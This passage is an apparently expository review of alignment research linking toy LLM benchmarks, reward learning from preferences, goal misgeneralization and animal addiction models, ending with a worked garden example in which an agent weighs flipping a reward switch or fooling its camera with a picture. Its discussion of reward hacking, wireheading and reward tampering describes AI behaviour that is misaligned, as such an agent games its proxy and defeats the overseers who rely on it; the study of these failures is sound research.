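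Both models largely succeeded when they had one need, which was to keep a level near a target despite random changes. When they had two independent needs, both often let one level climb far beyond its target. In another task, the models could harvest up to 10 units per step, split between two resources, and each resource brought less reward the more of it they had collected. Here too they often ended up harvesting only one resource, although their behavior improved when the prompt added that balance was beneficial.

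Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't give an overall failure rate. They published the logs and describe selected runs to illustrate the kinds of failure, and in these the slip began anywhere between step 2 and step 67:

| Task and model | When the slip began | State after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two needs, GPT-4o mini | On and off from step 8, for good at step 31 | B is 10,978 above its target of 100 |
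| Two needs, GPT-4o mini | Step 42 | B is 227 above its target |
| Two needs, GPT-4o mini | Step 67 | B is 131 above its target |
| Two harvests, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Step 3, complete by step 11 | 1,076 of A and 154 of B |
| Two harvests with the hint, GPT-4o mini | Step 2, complete by step 6 | 125 of A and 1,105 of B |

Some trials stayed balanced to the end. Even a full count of failures would give only a rough failure rate. If 3 of 10 trials failed, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Deciding when a failure began is also partly a matter of judgement. In the run that slipped at step 67, B was already 48 above its target at step 62.

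In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the study, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta suggest that the models may fall back on maximising a single objective, and also that they may be imitating their own recent actions. The individual runs fit imitation better, because they look more like number patterns that the model kept extending than like a growing drive for more. In the first run in the table, GPT-4o mini gave B 15 units, then 20, 25 and 30, and was up to 325 by step 99. Nothing limited the amount, so a model maximising B could have asked for a million straight away. In the run that slipped at step 42, the portions rose to about 10 and then fell step by step to 3. Both harvest runs also moved one unit at a time towards the limit of 10 and then stayed there.

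In the steps of the first run that the paper prints from step 27 onwards, the model gave A roughly the right amount whenever A was below its target, and gave B nothing on those steps. On all the other printed steps, it fed B. It could still correct a shortage right up to step 100, but it no longer waited when neither level was low, even though doing nothing was then the right action. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suspect that the models have difficulty waiting, though they point out that the same models waited without trouble when they had only one need.

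In *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint*, Pihlakas (2025) proposes experiments that could separate these explanations. In one, the model would see only the latest numbers and none of its earlier replies, so it would have nothing to imitate. In another, the option of doing nothing would have a positive name, in case the models are avoiding the number 0. If the first change stopped the slips and the second didn't, imitation would be the likely cause, and describing the models as wanting more and more of B would be misleading.

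### When the designer builds in the result

The designer of a toy world decides everything in it, so it is easy to build one in which the expected result is almost certain. *BioBlue* reports that the models usually didn't recover after a slip. But in the task with two needs, they could only raise a level, not lower it. In the first run in the table, B was 871 above its target at step 44. The largest drop in the printed steps is 7, so even 56 steps of waiting could not have brought B back. The final level is therefore a poor measure of whether the model recovered. A better measure is whether it stopped feeding B, which it could always do.

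The wording of a prompt can have a similar effect. The researchers asked the models how much they would "consume" and told them to "optimise for the best rewards". The prompt didn't force the result, since it also explained that consuming 0 was allowed and that the levels had targets. But a model might behave differently if the first choice were to wait. Running the task with several wordings would show how much the wording affects the results.

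Designers also choose worlds that suit their expectations. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas argues that goals with a set point are safer than unlimited ones, and the benchmarks accordingly penalise agents that simply maximise. This is a reasonable test, but an agent that fails for an unrelated reason can easily be mistaken for a maximiser. It would help to add a world in which holding back is the mistake, such as one where the agent has to store as much food as it can before winter. A maximiser should do well there, while an incompetent agent should fail in both worlds.

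A large set of possible drives creates a subtler risk. From 60 candidate instincts, a designer can choose more than five million different sets of five. If the designer tries sets until the agents share their food, the sharing shows mainly that the search was long enough. To learn whether those instincts really lead to sharing, the designer would have to fix the set and test it in new worlds not used in the search.

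Experimenters should also define failure before the runs begin. Pihlakas suggests an automatic rule that flags a run when the model maximises one objective for more than a set number of steps in a row, even though a different action would be best. People would check the rule by labelling runs themselves, ideally without knowing which condition each run came from.

The whole set-up can be tested in the same way. A colleague could supply one agent that follows the intended rules and another with a known fault, such as always eating when food is in reach, without revealing which is which. If the experimenter can't use their measure to distinguish the two, they are unlikely to find a fault that nobody planted.

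## Why do learned agents come to treat means as ends?

Seth Herd and Randall O'Reilly, who built several of the brain models described earlier, have also written about the faults a learning agent might develop. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a 2018 book chapter by Herd, Read and colleagues, describes four ways an agent that starts with good goals could end up pursuing something else.

Motivation drift is a learned change in what an agent values, as when a person learns to like mushrooms. Representation drift is a change in how an agent understands the world that alters what its goals apply to. Someone who decides that cows count as pets may start protecting cows without caring more about pets than before. Motivation hacking and representation hacking are deliberate, and both are forms of wireheading, in which an agent gains reward by altering the reward system or its inputs instead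 of doing the task. In motivation hacking, the agent edits the system that assigns value. In representation hacking, it changes what that system responds to, for example by simulating rabbits when it was supposed to look after real ones.

### Each remedy has a cost

People come to want money because it has led to things they already wanted. A designer could prevent this kind of motivation drift by fixing an agent's goals and making it predict whether each action will achieve them. But the agent would depend on a definition written before it had learned most of what it knows. If its goal is to make diamonds, defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, it may misapply the definition once it learns about quarks. A goal such as human happiness would be far harder to define.

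Herd and colleagues think people partly escape this problem because their values spread. A Christian who loses their faith often keeps helping the poor, because they have come to value helping for its own sake. An agent whose values spread this way would cope better with representation drift, but it would again be exposed to motivation drift. It might also be easier to tempt with simulations, because value can spread from real rabbits to simulated ones.

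| Design | Helps against | Makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goals, with every action judged by its predicted outcome | Motivation drift and, in part, both kinds of hacking | Representation drift, and the amount of computation each choice needs |
| Values that spread to whatever predicts reward | Representation drift | Motivation drift and both kinds of hacking |

As a possible compromise, they suggest that quick learned values could steer the agent's thoughts while full predictions decide its actions.

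The chapter argues for all of this but contains no simulation, and Herd and colleagues write that their analysis "by no means allows a reliable, certain conclusion". Animal experiments give good support to the claim that values spread, but the claim that this spreading protects an agent when its beliefs change rests on examples like the lapsed Christian. An experimenter could test this second claim by giving both kinds of agent the same goal, teaching them something that changes what the goal's definition covers, and comparing what they do next.

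### When a cue becomes worth having

*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues that tested whether animals want a cue only as a means to a reward. Rats first learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then made the sugar water unattractive by pairing it with illness, and gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water. The rats still pressed it. If they had wanted the cue only because it signaled sugar water, they should not have pressed the lever.

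Value can also pass from one cue to another. In experiments by Robert Rescorla, a visual cue came before food, and later a tone came before the visual cue, with no food. After the food lost its appeal, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone. Rigoli concludes that the tone's value had become fully independent of the food, though nobody has checked whether animals would work to hear the tone once the food is no longer appealing. The same independence keeps the lapsed Christian helping the poor, so whether it counts as a protection or a fault depends on whether the original value was good.

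A cue can predict reward without gaining value. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats learned that one cue came before a second, and only afterwards that the second came before food. When the first cue came on, they went to look for food, so they had worked out that it predicted food. But they wouldn't press a lever to get that cue. Rats did press for the first cue when the second already had value before the researchers paired the two. The temporal-difference rule gives the same result, because a cue gains value only if whatever follows it already has some.

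How the brain comes to value cues for their own sake is less clear. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, triggered dopamine bursts while rats were learning which cue followed which. In the simple account, the bursts should have given value to the cues that came just before them. The bursts did change what the rats learned about the order of events. But the rats wouldn't press a lever for those cues, although they would press one for the bursts themselves. A modeller can be fairly confident that animals come to value cues for their own sake, but not that dopamine bursts are enough to cause it.

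A place can have learned value without being an end. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent waits in a place that has a value of 1 but gives no reward. Under the temporal-difference rule, the first step of waiting produces an error of 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. As long as the agent keeps learning, the place loses value until the agent has no reason to stay. The agent would stay indefinitely if it received the place's value as reward on every step.

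### Parking on the means

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this mistake in a world with three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave reaches the means with a small probability ε at each step. At the means the reward is −1, and the agent can stay there or move on to the end, where the reward is a large number, M. From the end it always returns to the common state. The best policy is to keep moving, and the worst is to stay at the means and receive −1 at every step.

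Suppose the designer trains the agent on a proxy reward that is correct in the other two states but gives 1 for being at the means. In this worked example, which is not from the paper, M is 20. If ε is 1/15, a round trip takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state. If ε is 1/50, a round trip takes 52 steps on average.

| | ε = 1/15 | ε = 1/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward per step, moving | 21/17 (about 1.24) | 21/52 (about 0.40) |
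| Proxy reward per step, parking | 1 | 1 |
| What the trained agent does | Moves | Parks |
| True reward per step, moving | 19/17 (about 1.12) | 19/52 (about 0.37) |
| True reward per step, parking | −1 | −1 |

A round trip earns a proxy reward of 21 and parking earns 1 per step, so parking earns more per step when the trip takes more than 21 steps, which happens when ε falls below 1/19. The proxy is the same in both columns. An experimenter who tested it only where the trip is short would see perfect behaviour and might well conclude that the small extra reward was harmless.

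Marklund and colleagues call this mistake conflation and define it precisely. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V* if

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V*

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and up to 1. V* is how much more reward than average an agent can expect in total if it starts from a given state and acts in the best way. Rescaling all rewards, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best, so c and k allow for both. The degree of conflation is β. If it is 1, the proxy treats value entirely as reward.

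In the worked example, β is about 0.11 when ε is 1/15 and 0.10 when ε is 1/50. A little conflation is enough to make the agent park in this world. It does so once β exceeds about 0.07 with the longer trip and about 0.13 with the shorter one.

The first theorem in the paper generalises this. However small the degree of conflation, the agent will park if M is large enough and ε is small enough. A bigger prize makes the problem worse because it raises the value of the means, and with it the mistaken reward for standing there.

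The theorem applies only to this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some states with high value but low reward are easy to revisit. They leave the general proof to later work and note that real proxies are unlikely to fit their definition exactly.

### How human choices put the mistake into the reward

Designers sometimes conflate reward and value when they write a reward function by hand. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. But Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with rewards learned from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like their taste, or she may dislike it and choose them for her health. An assistant that wrongly assumes she likes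 the taste will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

In a common method, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, and an algorithm finds the rewards that best explain their choices. The algorithm assumes that people add up the reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also count the value of the state in which the clip ends, because people care about what will happen next.

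Suppose both clips start in the same state and last one step. The reward in the starting state is the same for both and cancels out, so people choose according to the value of the final states. The algorithm has no term for value, so it records the difference as reward. By the second theorem, if data is unlimited and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

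In the worked example with ε at 1/15, the learned rewards would be 0 for the common state, 16.8 for the means and 18.9 for the end. Parking would earn 16.8 per step and moving about 2.1, so the agent would park even in the world where the smaller mistake did no harm. The third theorem shows that this happens for any ε between 0 and 1, provided M is above a threshold, which is only about 1.08 when ε is 1/15.

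A fixed goal, the first remedy in Herd and colleagues' chapter, would not help with this. The means is already part of the goal the agent was given, so its motivation doesn't drift.

With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that severe misalignment follows here too, but their third theorem doesn't cover this case. They give an example from a more complex environment, in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned in broadly this way. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level would have ended the game, while staying on the top rung kept earning reward.

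The paper also describes a hypothetical therapist program for people who wash their hands compulsively. The program might learn from transcripts that it is good when a patient resists the urge for a minute. Because a cured patient leaves, the program could get more reward by repeating one-minute exercises forever. A provider would presumably notice and fix this fault, but the program might then come to treat another means as an end.

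*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes to remedy this by using people's choices between clips to estimate a reward for each state and action and, separately, a value for the state in which each clip ends. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid, but wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. They will prefer clips in which the robot heads left. If we assumed their beliefs were correct, we would conclude that they want something on the left. With separate estimates, the mistaken belief affects the value, which the agent can ignore, and the reward still favors reaching the treasure.

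Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two assumptions about people's preferences, and they recovered the right reward in simulations where choices were based on false beliefs. But the method needs suitable comparisons. It can't recover a reward that depends only on the state by comparing one-step clips with the same start, because the reward is the same for both clips. The 2025 paper also gives less reason for optimism, because separating means from ends perfectly may be too difficult, and even slight confusion between them can be enough to cause the failure.

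The problem may extend to language models, which also learn from people's preferences. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a partial output by imagining how it will continue, so reading their preference as an immediate reward is a mistake.

### When the reward is right and the goal is still wrong

Through goal misgeneralization, an agent can learn to treat a means as an end even when the reward contains no error. In one of the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents moved through a maze, picking up keys and using them to open chests. Only the chests gave a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the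 keys were useless. Sometimes they spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what they were already carrying.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happened more often than opening chests. This seems plausible, but they did not vary how often keys appeared while holding everything else constant.

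An experimenter can distinguish this from conflation by checking how much training reward the agent earns. The agent that stays put in the three-state world earns as much proxy reward as possible, so the fault is in the reward. The key collector competently does something it was never rewarded for, so it earns less.

The score needs to be compared with a baseline, because an agent can reach the right goal by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end got 59.13% of the coins when they appeared elsewhere. A baseline agent got 55.50%, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. The small difference could have come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

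Goal misgeneralization also differs from both kinds of drift. The agents in the CoinRun and key tests did not learn during those tests, so their values and understanding of the game were the same as at the end of training. Only the levels were new. To detect drift, an experimenter would give an agent the same levels before and after further learning. If the agent still recognised the same objects as coins but stopped going for them, its motivation would have drifted. If it still went for whatever it recognised as a coin, but now recognised different objects, its representation would have drifted.

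### Searching for levels where the agent fails

Varied training levels reduced goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, but a designer may not know which variation matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses an adversary, a program that selects training levels, to search for that variation. The adversary tends to select levels with high regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most it could have got.

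Suppose a simulated mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, where the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1 and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to that corner falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average reward. Ordinary training that gets within 0.01 of the best average could therefore produce this mouse, which would fail badly if the cheese were usually elsewhere. The first theorem in the paper makes this precise. The second shows that a policy whose regret is at most 0.01 in every level also has an average regret of at most 0.01 in any mixture of levels, including mixtures not used in training. This assumes that the agent can see the whole level.

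The researchers tested both approaches in three grid worlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse could learn to look for the dish. The third had 3 keys and 10 chests in the usual levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the rare ones. The share of rare levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at 0% and 100%. The test used only rare levels.

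With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until rare levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key worlds, and about 1% in the dish world, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the corner world, every version of regret-based training produced agents that pursued the right goal when 1% of levels were rare. The most advanced version stored high-regret levels, made small edits to them, and had access to the best possible score in each. It was robust in all three worlds, even with 1 rare level in 100,000.

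Designers don't usually know the best possible score, so a more practical version used the best score any agent had achieved in that level so far. In the world of keys and chests, this version did worse than ordinary training when combined with edited levels. Agents rarely scored well in levels with few chests, so the best recorded score was too low, and the adversary underestimated how far agents fell short of the best possible score. If training contained no rare levels, the adversary also needed edits that could create them.

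Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the rare levels. If it isn't, the method could make things worse. An agent that stays at the means has no regret under the mistaken reward, so the adversary would have nothing to correct, and it would push an agent that moved on from the means to stay there instead.

### Values that outlast their training

Large AI systems usually go through several stages of training with different rewards, so it matters whether later stages replace earlier values. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. All but 12 then had a second stage, usually with a different object. After training, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

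The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often. After the second stage, agents still valued the colour and shape of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither.

Brown and Young used a model inspired by theories of how animals learn associations to predict these preferences. In the model, each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal's total value is high enough. The following made-up example leaves out differences in how noticeable the features are, and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.

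| | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After further training on a red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the second stage begins, the red ring is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so only another 0.5 is left to split between red and ring. The agent learns to choose red rings reliably. But given a blue cross and a blue ring, it will choose the cross, even though crosses have brought no reward since the first stage. Brown and Young found this general pattern in their agents, where a feature shared by both goals became stronger and limited the value of the new feature.

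The full model has 57 fitted parameters for a larger set of 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million parameters each. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. Forecasting with a testbed requires this kind of advance prediction. But a version of the model that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not yet capture how early values shape later ones. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals.

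These results suggest that, at least in small networks, motivation drift adds new motivations to old ones more than it replaces them. This partly supports Herd and colleagues' idea that established values can survive a change elsewhere in the system. A designer who corrects a bad goal with further training may therefore leave part of it in place, and that part would affect behavior only in situations that the new training never covered.

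Findings about which features an agent comes to value are harder to generalize from one experiment to another. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched only in colour, 89% of the time.

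## Why do agents keep pursuing rewards that do them no good, or tamper with the reward itself?

An agent can understand its situation fairly well and still keep choosing something that does it no good. Research on animals and addiction offers several explanations, which differ in what would make the agent stop. A habit weakens after enough bad experiences, whereas in one influential model of addiction, every dose makes the next one more attractive.

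### Habits that lag behind the world

A habit relies on a stored value that only new experience can change, so the driver who has moved house still turns towards the old address. Having a choice seems to delay habits. Animals that choose between a lever for cherry-flavoured pellets and one for banana-flavoured pellets go on caring about what each lever delivers for longer than animals with a single lever. Drummond and Niv suggest this is because each action gets only half the practice, or because the two stored values are so similar that the animal has to predict the outcomes to decide. To produce a habit in an agent that can also plan, an experimenter should therefore train it on one action.

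Some researchers think addiction is largely a switch from planning to habit. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) reviews studies in which cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol made animals less sensitive to a drop in a reward's value. But someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs isn't following a well-practised routine. Habit also doesn't easily explain why an agent would continue after hundreds of bad experiences, since each one should lower the action's stored value.

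### Innate approach

Animals also respond to some cues without having to learn the response, such as by approaching a signal for food. In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) note that most models of learning treat predicting a reward and choosing an action separately. In animals, the prediction itself triggers a response, which can work against the animal's interests. The researchers added competition between these innate responses and learned actions to a reinforcement-learning model. They showed how it does harm in a maze and in an omission schedule, where making the innate response cancels the reward.

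A simplified, made-up version shows why learning doesn't solve the problem. A key lights up, and a pigeon then gets food worth 1 only if it doesn't peck the key. The pigeon has learned the correct values, 1 for waiting and 0 for pecking. But the lit key also produces an urge to peck, equal to twice the food the pigeon currently expects after the light. The pigeon pecks whenever this urge is greater than 1, the advantage of waiting.

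At first it expects nothing, so it waits and gets the food. With a learning rate of 0.1, its expectation rises to 0.52 after seven trials, and the urge reaches 1.04. On the eighth trial it pecks and loses the food, which lowers its expectation to 0.47 and the urge to 0.94. It waits on the ninth trial, gets the food and pecks again on the tenth. From then on it alternates and gets only half the food available. It would also alternate with a learning rate of 0.5.

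An experimenter who saw only the pecking might conclude that the pigeon valued pecking or hadn't learned the rule. The experimenter could check by replacing the lit key with a sound that fills the whole box, so the pigeon has nothing to approach. If the pigeon then got nearly all the food, the innate response probably caused the pecking.

### Wanting without liking

People usually want what they like, but the brain seems to handle the two separately. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson call the pleasure of consuming a reward "liking" and the motivation to get it "wanting". They argue that wanting depends on large and robust brain systems that include dopamine, while liking depends on smaller, more fragile ones and doesn't require dopamine. In their theory, addiction is mainly an excessive growth of wanting, so a person can crave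 a drug more without enjoying it more.

Part of the evidence comes from experiments, described by Redish, in which changing rats' dopamine affected how strongly rewards reinforced their behaviour but did not affect their facial expressions of pleasure. Changing their opioid signals did affect those expressions.

Wanting can also change without any new learning. Laboratory rats almost never run short of sodium, because their food contains plenty. In the salt experiments, rats learned that a cue came before an intensely salty taste, which they found disgusting. The researchers then depleted the rats' sodium. The rats immediately approached the cue, before they could learn that salt now tasted good.

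The cue's stored value can't explain this, because the rats learned it while salt disgusted them. Simple planning doesn't explain it either. A rat could predict that the cue meant salt, but all its memories of that salt were unpleasant. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposes that the body's current state changes the cue's value at the moment the cue appears. The need for salt has to add to the old value or replace it, because multiplying a negative value such as −1 by any positive number leaves it negative.

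The salt experiments are good evidence that wanting can change without learning, but weak evidence that wanting and liking are separate, because a lack of sodium increases both. They also make toy experiments harder to interpret. An agent that changes what it pursues as soon as its needs change isn't necessarily planning, because its designer may have given it a rule that adjusts the value of cues to its needs.

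### A prediction error that learning can't cancel

In ordinary learning, the reward prediction error shrinks as the agent comes to expect the reward. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, however well the user expects them. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, added this effect to the temporal-difference rule:

error = the larger of r + γV(next) − V(now) + D and D

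Here D is the dopamine surge that the drug produces, and the other symbols mean the same as before. Without a drug, D is 0 and Redish uses the ordinary rule. With a drug, the error is always at least D, so the value of the state that leads to the drug rises every time.

The following illustrative table compares the learned values of an ordinary reward of 1, an ordinary reward of 2, and a drug with a reward of 1 and a D of 1. The learning rate is 0.1, with no discounting and no further reward after the first.

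| Trials | Reward of 1 | Reward of 2 | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 5.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 10.34 |

The value of the natural reward levels off at 1, while the value of the drug grows without limit, by at least 0.1 per trial, because the error has a minimum. If D were simply added to the reward, the drug would behave like an ordinary reward of 2. After ten trials, the drug's value is almost the same with or without the minimum, so a short experiment could easily miss the difference.

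Redish's own simulations used a reward of 1 and a D of only 0.025. The reward explains why the simulated agent took the drug at first, and the slow growth from D explains why it later did so compulsively. The agent still responded to incentives. It chose the drug less often when the alternative was better, although this effect weakened as it gained experience with the drug. Higher costs also reduced its drug use, but only about half as steeply as they reduced its pursuit of natural rewards.

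Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit. In another version of the model, the effect of dopamine shrank by 1% with each dose, which kept all values finite. The agent behaved much as before. In the example above, the minimum increases of 0.1 would shrink in the same way and add up to only about 10, however many doses the agent took.

The model fits the distinction between wanting and liking fairly well. Redish notes that learned value is closer to wanting, since it guides choice and doesn't measure pleasure. An agent could therefore value a drug more and more while getting no more pleasure from it.

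### The forecast about blocking

Redish also used the model to predict that cocaine and other addictive drugs would not show blocking, a prediction that experiments could easily contradict. Blocking is the effect mentioned earlier in which an animal that already expects food after one cue learns little about a second cue presented with it. Suppose a light has a value of 1 and an experimenter then adds a tone. With an ordinary reward of 1, the error is 0 and the tone gains no value. If the reward is a drug with a D of 1, the error is still at least 1, and the tone gains at least 0.1 on the first trial.

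Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007 and found that blocking did occur with cocaine. *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor* (Jaffe, Pham and colleagues, 2014) argued that cocaine was a poor test. Cocaine prevents dopamine from being reabsorbed but tends to reduce the firing of dopamine neurons, while nicotine increases the brief bursts that are thought to signal errors.

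The researchers implanted catheters in 134 rats and gave each rat either food or nicotine. For ten days, half the rats in each group got the reward together with a first cue, while the others got the cue and the reward at different times. For the next four days, all the rats got the reward together with a second cue. The researchers then let the rats press a lever to turn on the second cue, and recorded the share of all lever presses that were on this lever. A share of 0.5 would mean the cue had no value.

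| Reward | First cue already predicted the reward | First cue did not predict the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Nicotine | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Blocking occurred with food but not with nicotine. This is weak support for the model, because neither nicotine group's pressing was significantly above 0.5. If the second cue gained hardly any value even when nothing blocked it, blocking could not have reduced that value much.

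Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had pressed most for the first cue after it had predicted nicotine. Their average share was 0.91 for the first cue and 0.74 for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. For the equivalent eight rats in the food group, the share dropped significantly, from 0.92 to 0.66. The nicotine result fits the prediction for rats that respond strongly to the drug. But with only seven rats, a drop of 0.17 could be real without reaching significance. The researchers had also chosen these rats for their high first scores, so some drop was likely in any case.

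Redish's 2021 review overstates how clear the result was. It reports that most rats showed normal blocking with nicotine, and that the high responders showed blocking with food but not with nicotine. In the experiment, the nicotine group as a whole showed no significant blocking, and each rat received either nicotine or food, not both.

### Other tests of the model

The model also predicted that every dose would raise the value of whatever led to it. Marks and colleagues trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. According to the model, the remaining lever should have gained value, because even a small dose produces a positive error. The results contradicted this prediction and suggest that the rats learned the lever had become worse.

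A third prediction did better. Redish expected experienced animals to have two dopamine surges, one at the cue and one at the drug. Researchers have since observed both, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum.

*Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of how the brain responds to drug cues. The researchers recorded the same dopamine neurons while rats heard a tone that predicted sugar water or a tone that predicted remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. If each dose raised the value of the drug cue, the neurons should have responded more to that cue. In 21 neurons, the researchers found no significant difference, although the rats worked harder for the drug than for the sugar water. A second experiment compared a cue for water with a cue for the same water plus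 the drug, and the neurons again responded similarly to both.

Exposure to the opioid remifentanil did have an effect, but it wasn't specific to drug cues. Neurons responded more strongly to the sugar cue, and even to a tone that predicted nothing, in rats that had received the drug than in rats that never had. One could object that the model assumes a brief surge, whereas remifentanil changed the neurons' firing over tens of seconds. In that case the equation might still hold, but it would apply to fewer drugs.

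*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revised Redish's model by assuming that long-term drug use raises the level of reward that the brain treats as normal. The revised model predicts blocking for cocaine, but Panlilio and colleagues had already found this effect, so it is weaker evidence for the model than a successful forecast would have been.

Redish has suggested another way to save the original idea. Only a minority of people and animals that take drugs become addicted, so the runaway growth may happen only in that minority, and averages over all the rats would hide it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute unless researchers pick out the vulnerable animals in advance. For example, they could find the rats that will cross an electrified floor to get cocaine and then test whether those rats show blocking. According to the 2021 review, nobody knows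 whether they do.

How much an agent seems to value a reward also depends on the test. Rats will press a lever more times for cocaine than for water sweetened with saccharin, but most choose the sweet water when they can have only one. Redish thinks the two tests probably engage different decision systems. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* explains the difference more simply, by noting that cocaine is a stimulant and builds up in the body while the rat works for more. When the researchers added a ten-minute delay after each reward, rats worked about as hard for cocaine as for sweet water. An experimenter could similarly overestimate how much a simulated agent values a reward if that reward also makes the agent faster or stronger.

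### When an agent can reach its own reward

A drug user changes the brain's reward signal from outside. Herd and colleagues point out that an artificial agent that could edit its own reward system would have something like a perfect drug, because it could keep the reward at its maximum without the usual side effects.

The idea of wireheading comes from a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly activate an electrode in their own brains. Redish adds that both people and animals have done this, sometimes ignoring many other rewards. The stimulation people sought most was not always the most pleasant, which again suggests that wanting and liking are separate.

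Those animals had to try the stimulation before they could learn to seek it. An agent that plans might tamper with its reward without having done so before, depending on how it judges the future. Herd and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary implant that makes every moment ecstatic and switches off long enough for the person to eat and stay healthy. Someone who wants the largest possible sum of future reward should accept it, but someone who judges the result by their present goals should refuse, because they can foresee that they would stop caring about those goals.

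The second person can correctly predict that the implant would delight them, but this prediction counts in the implant's favour only if being delighted is one of their present goals. Herd and colleagues say that a reinforcement-learning agent could work the same way if it judged each predicted future by its current reward function.

### A garden, a switch and a picture

A toy example makes the difference easy to calculate. An agent tends a garden that it sees through a camera. A program counts the healthy plants in the camera image and gives a reward of 1 for each step on which the agent tends them. If the agent stops, the plants die at once. The agent can instead spend two steps walking to a switch that fixes the reward at 10 per step forever, or two steps hanging a picture of a fuller garden in front of the camera, which brings a reward of 2 per step forever. The discount factor is 0.9.

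The table gives the discounted total that each kind of planning agent would assign to each option, assuming the agent correctly predicts what will happen. These are calculations, not results from trained agents.

| What the agent adds up | Tend the garden | Use the switch | Hang the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future reward | 10 | 81 | 16.2 |
| Healthy plants in the image, by its present goal | 10 | 0 | 16.2 |
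| Healthy plants in the garden, by its present goal | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The agent that adds up future reward uses the switch. If the switch were more than 17 steps away, discounting would make the picture the better option. Without the picture, the agent would use the switch if it were at most 21 steps away and tend the garden otherwise. An experimenter who left out the picture and happened to put the switch 25 steps away would never see the agent tamper, and might wrongly conclude that it had no reason to.

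A model-free learner that had never touched the switch would have no stored value for using it and would go on tending the garden. If it reached the switch while exploring, the large reward would reinforce whatever it had just done, and it would probably learn to go there. A lack of tampering early in training is therefore weak evidence that such an agent is safe. Starting some runs beside the switch to see whether the agent learns to use it would be more informative.

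### Why a human-like agent might still tamper

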